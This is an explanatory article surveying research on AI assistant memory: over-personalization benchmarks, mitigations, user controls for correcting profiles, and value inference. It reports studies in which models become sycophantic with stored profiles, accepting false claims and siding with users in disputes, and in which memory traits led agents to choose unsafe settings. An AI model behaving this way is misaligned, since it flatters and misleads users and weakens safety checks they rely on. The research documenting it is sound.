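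The table shows results for four of the ten models tested, first with the standard prompt and then with the standard prompt plus two sentences instructing the model to include only preferences appropriate to the task and to suppress the others.

| Model | Misapplication, standard prompt | Appropriate application, standard prompt | Misapplication, added instruction | Appropriate application, added instruction |
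|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 88% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 87% |

With the standard prompt, Gemini followed unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. Its messages also achieved their purpose less well when the profile included preferences, with their average score falling from 4.9 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, while GPT-5.2's barely changed. A low misapplication rate can be misleading by itself, because a model can get one by making little use of the profile. Mistral 7B had the lowest rate, 38%, but it followed only half of the suitable preferences.

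Every model could list the user's preferences when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain these results. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help. When Yoon and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without it, the reasoning versions followed more of the preferences that fit the task but also more of those that didn't. In one reasoning trace, the model treated the newsletter format, the sarcastic tone and the nickname as requirements and ticked them off one by one.

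The standard prompt probably caused much of the misapplication. It told models that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed" and never mentioned leaving any out. This wording was realistic, since the researchers based it on the template that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's memory in September 2025. Gemini's misapplication rate fell from 86% to 13% when two sentences were added to the prompt, which suggests that it could already tell what suits a bank.

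The wording of the entries may also have contributed. Some entries describe a user who "prefers responses" in a certain style, which literally applies to how the assistant should talk to the user, not to how the user wants to address a loan officer. An entry such as "likes jokes when chatting with the assistant" would make the scope explicit, though Yoon and colleagues didn't test whether this would help.

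DeepSeek-R1, another language model, judged whether each message followed each preference. It agreed with a human annotator on 89% of 300 cases. The researchers had people judge whether a preference was suitable, which is a harder question.

### Rejecting a preference, then using it anyway

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found that models often recognize that a preference is unsuitable but use it anyway. They tested four open models with up to 31 billion parameters on BenchPreS and a second benchmark, RPEval. In one condition, a model only had to label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress", and in another it only had to write the answer.

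Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable BenchPreS preferences when it labelled them. But when Gemma wrote the messages, GPT-5.4 gave the messages an average leakage score of 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. With Gemma's reasoning mode on, the score was about the same, at 9.6.

The researchers next checked whether the model still represented which preferences were suitable when it had to write an answer. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. The probes could still separate suitable from unsuitable preferences, so the information was present during the writing task.

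Jang and colleagues then asked models to label the preferences and write the answer in a single response. Ministral-3-8B had rejected 84% of unsuitable BenchPreS preferences when it only had to label them, but rejected 19% when it also had to answer. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models more often made a wrong decision and followed it than made a right decision and ignored it.

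A further experiment measured how far the prospect of writing an answer shifts the decision. At the moment when the model chooses a label, the researchers calculated:

decision score = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

The score is the logarithm of the odds of applying the preference. The researchers compared three prompts, all requesting the same labels. In the first they requested only the labels, in the second they also requested the fixed phrase "Task completed." afterwards, and in the third they also requested a personalized answer afterwards. They measured the score before the model wrote anything in the second step, so only the instruction could affect it.

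On BenchPreS, telling models to write an answer raised the average score by 1.3 to 5.2, depending on the model. An increase of 1.3 multiplies the odds of applying a preference by about 3.5, and an increase of 5.2 multiplies them by more than 170. Telling models to write the fixed phrase changed the average score by less than 0.5 in either direction.

The scores of suitable and unsuitable preferences rose together, and in almost every case the models ranked suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before. Jang and colleagues call this shared rise an apply bias. It is like a smoke alarm with its threshold set too low, which reacts more strongly to a fire than to burnt toast but goes off for both.

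The apply bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Gemma had to label the preferences before answering, it still rejected 90% of the unsuitable BenchPreS preferences, and its leakage score fell from 9.4 to 1.8. If the bias in its decisions were the main problem, making it decide and answer together should have helped much less. Perhaps Gemma doesn't weigh each preference at all unless prompted to. This can't be determined from the scores, which measure only decisions that the model states.

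These results resemble Jones and Harris's essay experiment in that the models had the relevant information about the situation but used it too little. However, the models were deciding whether to use a preference, not inferring anything about the user, so a model could put jokes in a loan application without inferring that the user is a joker.

### Memories in unrelated answers

Formal letters are only one place where a profile can intrude. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested more ordinary questions. They started from LoCoMo's long conversations, cast one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant, and built 1,700 questions about 20 users. The questions cover three faults:

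- **Irrelevance:** The answer brings up the user's life when the question has nothing to do with it. For example, someone who often talks about cooking asks how two web protocols, HTTP and HTTPS, differ. Harder "baiting" questions sound related to the user's interests but aren't about the user.
- **Repetition:** The assistant gives nearly the same answer to different questions about one of the user's interests.
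- **Sycophancy:** The assistant accepts a false claim, confirms a memory that it doesn't have, or takes the user's side in a moral dispute whatever the circumstances.

A language model scored irrelevance and sycophancy. For repetition, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measured how similar each pair of answers was, and subtracted the average similarity from 1. They tested six models without memory, with simple retrieval of past conversations, and with three more elaborate memory systems. GPT-4o-mini's results show the general pattern, with 100 as the best possible score:

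| Memory | Unrelated questions | Baiting questions | Repetition | False claims | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 72 | 81 | 83 |
| Simple retrieval | 78 | 59 | 63 | 39 | 56 |
| Mem0 | 48 | 46 | 56 | 44 | 46 |
| MemU | 38 | 37 | 54 | 38 | 40 |
| MemOS | 43 | 37 | 55 | 39 | 42 |

Adding memory lowered every model's overall score, by 26% to 61%. The comparison is a little unfair on the irrelevance questions, because a model without memory of the user's cooking can't bring it up. Repetition is also hard to interpret, since an assistant should take a user's nut allergy into account every time it suggests a meal. GPT-4o-mini's drop on false claims is more worrying, because it handled them fairly well without memory.

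Hu and colleagues found two likely causes of the irrelevant answers. The memory systems returned entries even when none were relevant, probably because their designers didn't want to miss any that were. On average, the models also gave each word fragment from memory more than twice as much attention as each fragment of the user's question. Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, so this pattern is consistent with attention causing the irrelevant answers but doesn't prove it.

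Unlike BenchPreS, OP-Bench runs the conversations through real memory systems. But it scores the answers, so a low score could result from a badly written memory entry, poor retrieval or poor judgment by the model.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a memory from one area of life shapes an answer about another. They gave 18 models a short list of memories, usually about ten, followed by a question. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how badly irrelevant memories had affected it, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a failure. The median model failed on 53% of the 200 questions in this part of the test. GPT-5.2 failed on 4%, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 failed on 91%.

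These figures don't estimate how often users meet the problem. The researchers used a search program that looked for combinations of memories and questions likely to make models fail, and then had people check that the results were realistic. Each model also answered every question three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure for that question. If each answer had an independent 22% chance of failing, the model would fail on about 53% of questions:

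1 − (1 − 0.22)³ ≈ 0.53

If models instead failed every time on some questions and never on others, the rate for single answers would be 53%. The true figure for the median model probably lies between the two.

The irrelevant memories affected the answers. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between questions, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original level. In one common type of failure, the model applied the user's attributes to another person in a similar position. For example, an assistant might recommend Nirvana records for the user's nephew because the user likes the band.

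A trait in a profile can also affect what an assistant does. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are assistants that can act through other software. Memories of traits such as impatience or a preference for minimal effort changed the settings the agents chose for safety-critical tasks. The average failure rate rose from 5% without memory to over 50% with it. An accurate memory could still lead an agent to the wrong choice, because someone who hates waiting in a queue may still want every safety check at work.

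### Profiles that make assistants more agreeable

PersistBench also has 200 questions that call for an objective answer, each paired with a profile that records a related belief or claim about the user's identity. The median model failed on almost 98% of them, and even GPT-5.2 failed on 59%. PersistBench used the same search method and three-answer rule here, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. But failures became much less common when Pulipaka and colleagues removed the memories.

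Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They recruited 38 American college students, who spent two weeks using a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI assistant. Each student had one continuous conversation with the chatbot, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. A language model then condensed each conversation into a profile.

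The researchers next asked five models for advice on ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They gave the models either no background, a student's full conversation, or the condensed profile. GPT-4o decided whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong, and answers that did not were counted as too agreeable.

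| Model | Too agreeable with no background | Change with full conversation | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |

In the MIT article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports that a condensed profile had the greatest impact, but this was true of three of the five models. The result is striking for those three because the profile contained less information about the student than the conversation it came from.

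However, the profile may not have caused the increase. The researchers presented it with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Bensal and colleagues also found that a prompt presenting material as memories increased sycophancy. Giving models the full conversation with the same instruction, and the profile without it, would show how much the profile and the instruction each contributed.

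Some of the effect may not depend on the user. Llama became 15 points more agreeable, and Gemini 9 points, when given unrelated synthetic conversations of similar length. Shomik Jain, the paper's lead author, suggested to Zewe that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

GPT-4o's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators about 82% of the time, so the smaller changes are less certain than the larger ones. The study also didn't check whether the profiles were accurate, so its results don't show whether models became more agreeable because a profile exaggerated a student's good qualities or simply because the model had any information about the student.

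In a second part of the study, two models explained political issues with and without access to each student's conversation, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. Access to the conversation improved the match only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, and then by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A more accurate picture of the user produced more mirroring here, so correcting mistakes in the profile could make mirroring worse.

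### Deciding before answering

The simplest remedy is an instruction like the one in BenchPreS, which reduced appropriate personalization by at most four percentage points in the four models above. With that instruction, DeepSeek still followed 41% of unsuitable preferences.

Jang and colleagues went further by separating the decision from the answer. In their method, the model first labels each preference in a call of its own, when it doesn't yet have to write anything. A second call then supplies those labels and asks for the answer. On BenchPreS, this greatly reduced leakage and also made all four models at least about as good at following suitable preferences:

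| Model | Leakage, answer only | Leakage, separate decision | Suitable preferences, answer only | Suitable preferences, separate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 9.3 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 9.0 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.4 | 1.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

GPT-5.4 scored all four columns on a scale from 1 to 10. Lower scores are better for leakage, and higher scores are better for suitable preferences.

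The extra call makes every answer slower and more expensive. It also worked less well in the part of RPEval where models had to infer preferences from earlier conversation. Both Ministral models leaked more there when they decided in a separate call than when they decided and answered together. Real profiles often mix stated and inferred preferences, so the large gains on BenchPreS may not carry over to them.

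The researchers also tried to correct the apply bias. They estimated the average shift for each model and dataset and subtracted it from the decision score before the model chose a label. Ministral-3-8B then rejected 71% of unsuitable BenchPreS preferences, up from 15%. This is good evidence that the shift contributes to the errors, but the correction is less practical as a remedy because it requires access to the model's internal scores and a new estimate for each kind of task. It also didn't change Gemma's leakage on the part of RPEval that states preferences explicitly.

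### Filtering memories before the model reads them

Most retrieval systems select memories by how close they are in meaning to the request, so a developer could require a closer match. Pulipaka and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, which reduced the average failure rate for leakage from 50% to 0% and for sycophancy from 88% to 14%.

This removed almost all of the useful personalization. PersistBench includes 100 questions that a model can answer properly only by using the profile, and the failure rate on them rose from 20% to 97%. Similarity is a poor guide to relevance. A note about the user's nut allergy may not look much like a request for a birthday cake recipe, but it could be the most important thing to know.

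Letting a language model choose the memories filtered them less strictly. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, and failures on the useful questions rose from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, perhaps because a stored belief about a subject looks relevant to a question about that subject.

Zhang and colleagues report a better trade-off with MemGate, a small neural network between the memory store and the model. It compares each retrieved memory with the request and weakens the parts that seem inappropriate for the task. With GPT-4o-mini in a personal agent called OpenClaw, leakage fell from 27% to 3.5%, while the agent's recall score on LoCoMo rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. However, LoCoMo doesn't measure whether users still get suggestions that suit them.

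Hu and colleagues tried five existing methods that either ask the model to assess retrieved memories or compress those memories before it answers. The methods that raised OP-Bench scores the most, by up to 20%, often lowered LoCoMo scores, by as much as 8.5%. The methods that kept LoCoMo scores stable raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. None came close to the score of the same model without memory.

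Guo and colleagues also credit OP-Bench with a filter called Self-ReCheck, which rechecks each retrieved memory and passes on only those useful for the current question. They argue that usefulness is too narrow a test. A memory can be relevant and still concern the wrong person, contradict something the user has said since, or touch on a subject the user asked the assistant not to raise.

Training could teach models to make these distinctions themselves. Yoon and colleagues recommend training examples in which a model considers each preference and rejects the unsuitable ones, and Pulipaka and colleagues suggest penalizing inappropriate use of memory. Neither group tested its proposal.

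### The Reconsider procedure

Guo and colleagues turned their interviews with companion users into a set of instructions called Reconsider. Before using a memory, the model has to make five checks:

1. Is it about the right person, and is it still true?
2. Has the user permitted this use of it?
3. Would the answer be worse without it?
4. Is there a reason to use it now?
5. Does it support the conclusion that the model wants to draw?

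The fifth check addresses overgeneralization most directly. The instructions warn that one bad night doesn't define a personality, and they tell the model not to infer habits or motives that the memory doesn't support. After the checks, the model can ignore the memory, use it without saying so, mention it or ask the user first. This all happens in a single call, so the model still reads even the memories it decides to ignore.

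The researchers wrote 80 scenarios based on the interviews and gave them to five models, once with Reconsider and once with brief instructions. Two language models, GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1, compared the 400 pairs of answers without labels showing which used Reconsider. GPT-6 Pro rated the Reconsider answer better in 37% of pairs, the other answer better in 21%, and the rest as ties. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 51% and 28%. The improvement was clear for DeepSeek and Gemini but uncertain for GPT and Claude.

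Much of Reconsider's advantage over the brief instructions may come from its general advice about conversation rather than its checks on memory. To test this, the researchers removed the rules about memory and compared the resulting version with the full procedure on DeepSeek and Claude. The full procedure's lead in the share of pairs won was only 6 points with one judge and 8 with the other. On the same two models, it had led the brief instructions by 22 and 20 points.

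The judges also disagreed often, choosing the same answer in only 68% of the pairs where both had a preference. They disagreed more often when GPT had written the answers, and each judge rated answers from its own company's models relatively favourably. Guo and colleagues suggest that the judges may favour their own model family, though different standards could also explain the pattern. The researchers do not claim that users would prefer Reconsider.

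The Reconsider procedure worked well in one scenario, in which a user who had worried about an exam for two weeks wanted help celebrating after it went well. With the brief instructions, DeepSeek told the user to put aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which brought up anxiety from before the exam again. With Reconsider, it mentioned only some recent tension and suggested a good meal, a film or a walk.

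In another scenario, a user was sleeping badly and frustrated about "that thing". The profile listed two likely causes, a delayed team project and a lease renewal. With the brief instructions, Grok named both and asked which one the user meant. With Reconsider, it said it couldn't guess and asked the user to identify the problem. Both judges preferred the first answer. Reconsider's instructions allow a model to offer likely topics in such a case, but Grok withheld them, leaving the user to explain something the profile already contained.

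## How users find and correct a wrong profile

Users can repair a profile themselves, but they have to notice the error, find the entry or conversation behind it, change it, and check that later answers improve. A correction can fail at any of these steps.

### Noticing the error

Many people have no reason to read their profile until an answer looks odd. In an audit by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT had written about 96% of the entries without being asked by the user, so users may not know what their profiles contain.

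The report reprinted in Hindustan Times gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about training for a marathon, then tears a knee ligament and never mentions it. Every later meal plan and workout suits a very active person. The plans don't look wrong, because a chatbot might suggest them to anyone who asked about fitness. To see the profile's influence, the user would need to compare them with what the chatbot would have suggested without it.

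Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf. They measured how much an outsider could work out about an agent's hidden user profile from the choices it made in response to ordinary requests. For example, an agent might recommend vegetarian restaurants although nobody has mentioned diet. The profile might explain this, but so might some detail of the request or the model's usual behavior. If the agent also picks vegetarian catering for a meeting, the profile becomes a more likely explanation.

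The researchers compared the outsider's conclusions with what the system held about each synthetic user. They measured the match with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of conclusions that were correct with the share of the user's information that the outsider found. Conclusions drawn from the text of the first reply scored only 0.003. After about 15 further requests, each chosen based on earlier answers, the score reached 0.65. A fixed list of about as many requests reached 0.28, so the choice of requests mattered more than their number.

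Li and colleagues also tested their method on three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and Mem0. It scored 0.50 on average with at most three requests, compared with 0.18 for the best alternative. They tested only 20 stored facts per service, so these figures are imprecise. In the personal agent OpenClaw, the first answer revealed the stored preference in all 25 cases, though the researchers had selected preferences they knew the agent had kept.

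An ordinary user's one advantage over an outsider is knowing the truth about themselves. Someone who eats meat will wonder why an assistant keeps suggesting vegetarian restaurants. But few people compare an assistant's choices across unrelated tasks, and a plausible suggestion gives them no reason to.

Users can check how a profile affects an answer by asking the same question with and without it. ChatGPT allows this through a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option. The answers may differ by chance, so it helps to ask several times in each mode. One of the defences that Li and colleagues tested makes the same comparison automatically and withholds choices that depend on the profile. It hid more of the profile than the other defences on average, but it made the agents less useful, because the choices that reveal a user's preference are often the ones that satisfy it.

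### Finding the source

When an answer looks suspicious, the user has to find out what influenced it. ChatGPT may list Sources below a personalized response, including past chats, saved memories, files and connected emails. The user can open a source or mark it as irrelevant. Claude links to the earlier chats it refers to and shows when it has searched them. Google says Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the connected information it used.

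OpenAI warns that Sources may leave out some of the factors behind a response, and that the memory summary gives only a high-level view. Jarin and colleagues tested five assistants and found that they store more than they show. Asking the assistant doesn't reliably fill these gaps, because its explanation of its own answer may be a guess.

Gemini adds a Memory history, which shows when information entered the profile or changed. The TechRadar reviewer, who had found his experiments listed among his interests, thought this let users see to some extent how the details had changed. A date can also help a user remember what led to an entry.

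Shared accounts make the search harder. In another example from the Hindustan Times reprint, one person polishes a résumé and someone else on the same account later gets job-hunting suggestions. The second person won't recognize the résumé conversation, and deleting the entry could make the assistant less helpful to the first.

### A dashboard for the model's guesses

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment that let people see what a model had inferred about them and change it immediately. Their display for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, showed inferences from the current conversation rather than a stored profile. Linear probes read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's internal activity, and the display gave a confidence level for each.

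The researchers could also change the chatbot's answers by using a second set of probes to push the model's activity towards a different value. In one test, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then asked the chatbot for a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the dashboard visible, and one with controls for changing it. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

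Eight participants said they were surprised that the model had a profile of them or that the profile was so accurate. Even a wrong profile could explain the chatbot's behaviour. One man had said nothing about his gender but kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as female.

Seeing the picture affected trust in both directions. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had judged them, and the controls helped because people could fix mistakes. But nearly half of the participants used those controls to uncover biased answers, which often reduced their trust:

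- **Gender:** Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman was sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".
- **Socioeconomic status:** One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives. When he set his status towards low, the chatbot planned eight days.
- **Education:** One participant found that changing education or socioeconomic status made the answer much shorter.

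These are individual comparisons, and some of the differences could be chance. The participants were mostly students and researchers, and the model is several generations old. Still, the comparisons show a problem that a more accurate profile would not solve. A woman who corrects the model's guess about her gender may get worse answers because the model then applies stereotypes about women. One participant told the chatbot she was a girl, got no hiking recommendation, and asked it why.

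Microsoft hid Bing's early profiles after users objected to the descriptions, but most of these participants wanted to see theirs. On average, they rated their wish to see the profile at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. Five found the display uncomfortable, and one participant pointed out that a poor person might dislike having to select "low" by hand.

### What the controls leave in place

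Current assistants show users written profiles rather than readings of the model's internal state. All the main assistants let users view, change and delete what is stored. But the same fact may be in a saved entry, a summary, an old chat and a connected email, and most controls affect only some of these.

| Action | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or delete remembered information | The original chat, file or email stays | The original chat stays, with a separate switch for searching it | The original chat stays |
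| Delete the original chat | A separate saved memory stays | Memory entries from the chat stay | Data in connected services stays |
| Use a temporary chat | Existing memories still apply unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" | Claude's existing memory stays, but the chat adds nothing to it | Google keeps the chat for 72 hours |
| Switch memory off | Past chats stay | "Pause" keeps the memory, and "Reset" deletes it permanently | Past chats stay |

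Microsoft told the Journal that Copilot users can update or delete specific memories, delete all of them, or turn off personalization and memory.

A mistake deleted from ChatGPT's memory can return if the user switches Memory off and later turns it back on, because ChatGPT may build new memories from the chats that remain. The old request for bands like Nirvana could then produce the same entry again. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a saved memory fully to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to remove the information from any files or connected apps.

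In Claude's previous memory system, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the summary. Anthropic says that entries in the newer system remain after the conversation behind them expires or the user deletes it. Someone who deletes a conversation to correct a mistaken entry could therefore leave the entry in place and lose the only record of why they made the request.

Gemini's connected apps create a similar problem. Google tells users to delete every chat that contains something they want Gemini to forget. But a receipt for a brother's concert tickets may still be in Gmail, where Gemini can find it unless the user disconnects the app or deletes the email. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) confirms that deleting Gemini activity doesn't delete data held by other services.

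Users can also block a subject without deleting it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete its source. Google told the Journal that Gemini users can stop specific information from resurfacing while keeping personalization on. Blocked information may still influence answers. An assistant could stop mentioning a user's money worries but still recommend better-paid jobs because of them, and the user would be even less likely to notice the influence.

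Temporary chats prevent errors instead of correcting them. An uncle could use one to shop for his nephew, and the request would never be added to his own profile. But he would have to foresee that the assistant might misread the request, and he would also lose anything useful in the conversation. If he saved a temporary chat in ChatGPT, it would become a regular chat that Memory could use.

Projects let users limit memory without turning it off. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and ChatGPT has a project-only setting that stops information from passing into or out of a project. Brian Del Rosario, whose chatbot kept bringing up his divorce, created a similar separation by using different chatbots for different parts of his life. Mike Taylor, the consultant who didn't want a British pub, turned memory off.

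### Deleting, reversing and narrowing an entry

A correction is also a request made in a particular situation, so an assistant can overgeneralize it, as Del Rosario's chatbot did when he corrected one travel plan. An assistant could also overgeneralize "I don't like golf", the parent's correction in Google's golf example.

Suppose that the uncle's profile contains "User likes Nirvana" because he once asked for similar bands as a birthday present. He has three ways to correct it:

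| Correction | New entry | He asks for music for himself | He asks for another present for his nephew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | None | The assistant makes no assumption | He has to explain the nephew's taste again |
| Reverse | "User dislikes Nirvana" | The assistant avoids grunge, which he may enjoy | The assistant may avoid the nephew's favourite band |
| Narrow | "User asked for bands like Nirvana as a present for his nephew" | The assistant makes no assumption | The assistant can build on the last present |

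Deleting an entry is quick and suits invented entries or facts the user will never need again. Its main weakness is that the assistant may rebuild the entry from the old chat. Reversing an entry makes sense only if the opposite is true. The uncle never said he disliked Nirvana, so the reversed entry would be as poorly supported as the original.

Narrowing keeps the most useful information here, but it takes more effort and stores a fact about the nephew, who may never have used the assistant. The condition could also disappear again, as conditions did in Garg and colleagues' tests, if a later merge shortened the uncle's sentence to "Nirvana". He could reduce this risk by adding "This is not evidence of my own taste."

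ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept corrections in the user's own words, so users can narrow an entry without a special control. Gemini asks a follow-up question when a correction is unclear, according to TechRadar. That could help the golfer's parent if Gemini asked whether the dislike also applied to watching the son play.

People can be put off correcting a system by the fear that a correction will change too much. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied software that generates a new screen layout for each task. They showed ten people finished layouts and asked what they would change. Some could describe a change but hesitated to request it because they didn't know what else it would affect. One feared that the system would "change the design of everything", and another wanted to alter only the part he had selected.

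In a follow-up with 12 people, participants' choices about one layout poorly predicted their choices about the next. One participant picked a weekly calendar for one page and a list of badges for another. Such comparisons were rare because people seldom faced the same choice twice. Their preferences about how the software should ask them questions were more consistent. Three participants used the software for several more days, and all three wanted one profile that they could adjust for particular tasks. Three people are too few to represent users in general, but a general default with task-specific exceptions is a sensible model for corrections.

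### Checking that later answers change

Saving a correction to the profile doesn't guarantee that the assistant will follow it. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, describes repeatedly telling ChatGPT to ask reflective questions one at a time instead of in a list. ChatGPT stored several versions of this instruction, including "User prefers to be asked diagnostic questions one by one," but didn't follow it reliably.

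Joshi also asked ChatGPT what information it had about her personal life, and its answer didn't fully match the list of saved memories. This left her unsure which memories counted and whether editing them would change anything. She wanted to limit the use of information by subject, for example by letting health conversations affect only health advice.

Her account dates from July 2025, and ChatGPT's controls have improved since then. Users can now correct a summary, see some of the sources behind an answer and confine memory to a project. The model may also follow preferences better. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures, in which preference adherence rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. Those figures cover preferences in general rather than corrections.

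Some users think the new system gives them less control. In a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says saved memories had served as "a lightweight configuration layer", meaning a set of fixed instructions. A summary that ChatGPT keeps rewriting is less suitable for this. According to OpenAI's help page, information drawn from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember, whereas saved memories stay until the user deletes them.

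Experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether corrections last. In Sun and colleagues' small pilot, models never withdrew an inference after the user contradicted it. An admitted mistake did help in Bensal and colleagues' tests with Mem0. Neither experiment tested a finished product's editing controls or followed real users for weeks after a correction.

Users who check for themselves can easily stop too soon. Suppose that a wrong entry affects one relevant answer in four, and that the correction did nothing. The chance of seeing three good answers in a row is still 0.75³, or about 42%. After ten good answers it falls to about 6%. (The one in four is invented, and the calculation assumes that the answers are independent.)

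Li and colleagues' results suggest varying the task as well. The uncle could ask for a playlist in one new chat, and for a concert to attend or a poster for his living room in another. He shouldn't mention Nirvana or the correction, because the assistant could then answer correctly from the chat itself without using the corrected profile.

### The right to rectification

Article 16 of the GDPR also gives users in the European Union the right to have a company correct inaccurate personal data about them and complete data that are incomplete, for example by adding a statement. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, which is broad enough to include an inference such as "User likes Nirvana". An inference can be harder to prove wrong than a date of birth, because the user did ask about the band and only the user knows why. The right to complete data may fit such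 cases better, since the uncle could add that the records were a present. Google acknowledges that users may have the right to ask it to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses, and accepts requests through its help centre or a menu below each response. It also directs eligible users to the memory summary, which matters because a mistaken belief can shape Gemini's advice without appearing in a response.

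## What a wrong profile does to inferring a person's values

A wrong entry about music might lead to a few bad playlists, but a wrong entry can do more harm when an assistant uses the profile to judge what matters to someone. When a person asks an assistant to plan a move to another city, the assistant has to settle many questions they never discussed, such as whether a shorter commute is worth a higher rent. It has to do this by value inference, which means working out what a person cares about from what they say and do.

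### From a request to a value

A request is what someone asks for on one occasion. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, distinguish a preference, which is what a person selects over something else, from a value, which is what the person considers important. They use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as "trans-situational goals" that guide a person's life. An assistant that moves from a request to a value therefore has to assume more at each step:

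| Level | Example | What the assistant has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Find me the cheapest flight on Tuesday" | Only that the user meant it |
| Preference | The user prefers cheap flights to comfortable ones | The user had a real choice, was choosing for themselves and would choose the same way again |
| Value | Thrift matters to the user | The preference holds in other areas of life, and the user holds it for the sake of saving money |

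An assistant can't reliably infer a preference from a request made under an employer's price cap, because the traveller never had a real choice. Even when the preference is real, the assistant can infer the wrong value from it. Someone who always books cheap seats with their own money may be saving for a daughter's university fees. An assistant that records thrift as the value would suggest the cheapest tutor for her, when tutoring may be the last thing this parent wants to economize on.

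*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ranking of options doesn't include the reasons for it. A person might put career before relationships out of ambition or because of pressure from other people, and the ranking would be the same. Preferences inferred from behaviour also mix values with impulse purchases, passing fads and addictions.

Much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, defines values in terms of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this the dominant approach in theory and practice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that the usual training methods treat preferences as if they never changed and were the same for everyone. One person's birthday errand hardly matters in training data from thousands of people, but it could be a large part of the evidence in a profile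 of that person.

Yun and colleagues tested how well a model can infer values from ordinary conversation. Twenty people, mostly in their early twenties, each sent about 159 messages over several weeks to Day, a chatbot that played a friend and ran on Claude Sonnet 4. A model then used each person's chats to answer a 57-question values survey on that person's behalf, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own.

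The values the model inferred moderately matched participants' survey answers. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one drawn from their own survey answers to the one the model had inferred. Even so, 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues caution that a persuasive explanation can sway people's judgment of an inference, so this belief is evidence of how convincing the model was rather than how accurate it was.

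One participant said that if she kept talking about work, the chatbot's impression of her would rest on that, "but my job is just a certain part of my life." Another noticed that the model ranked technology and mathematics above subjects he had never mentioned. Both had discussed what was on their minds that month, and the model had to treat those topics as a sample of what they cared about in general.

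### Leaving out the situation

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to infer values from an action. If the situation is not itself evidence of the person's values, then:

P(values | action, situation) ∝ P(action | values, situation) × P(values)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(values) is the assistant's estimate before the action, and P(action | values, situation) is the probability that someone with those values would act this way in that situation. An assistant that has lost the situation has to assume another, most naturally an ordinary day on which the person can do as they like. The assistant in the flight example did this when it ignored the employer's price cap and came to assign a probability of 0.89 to the traveller being thrifty.

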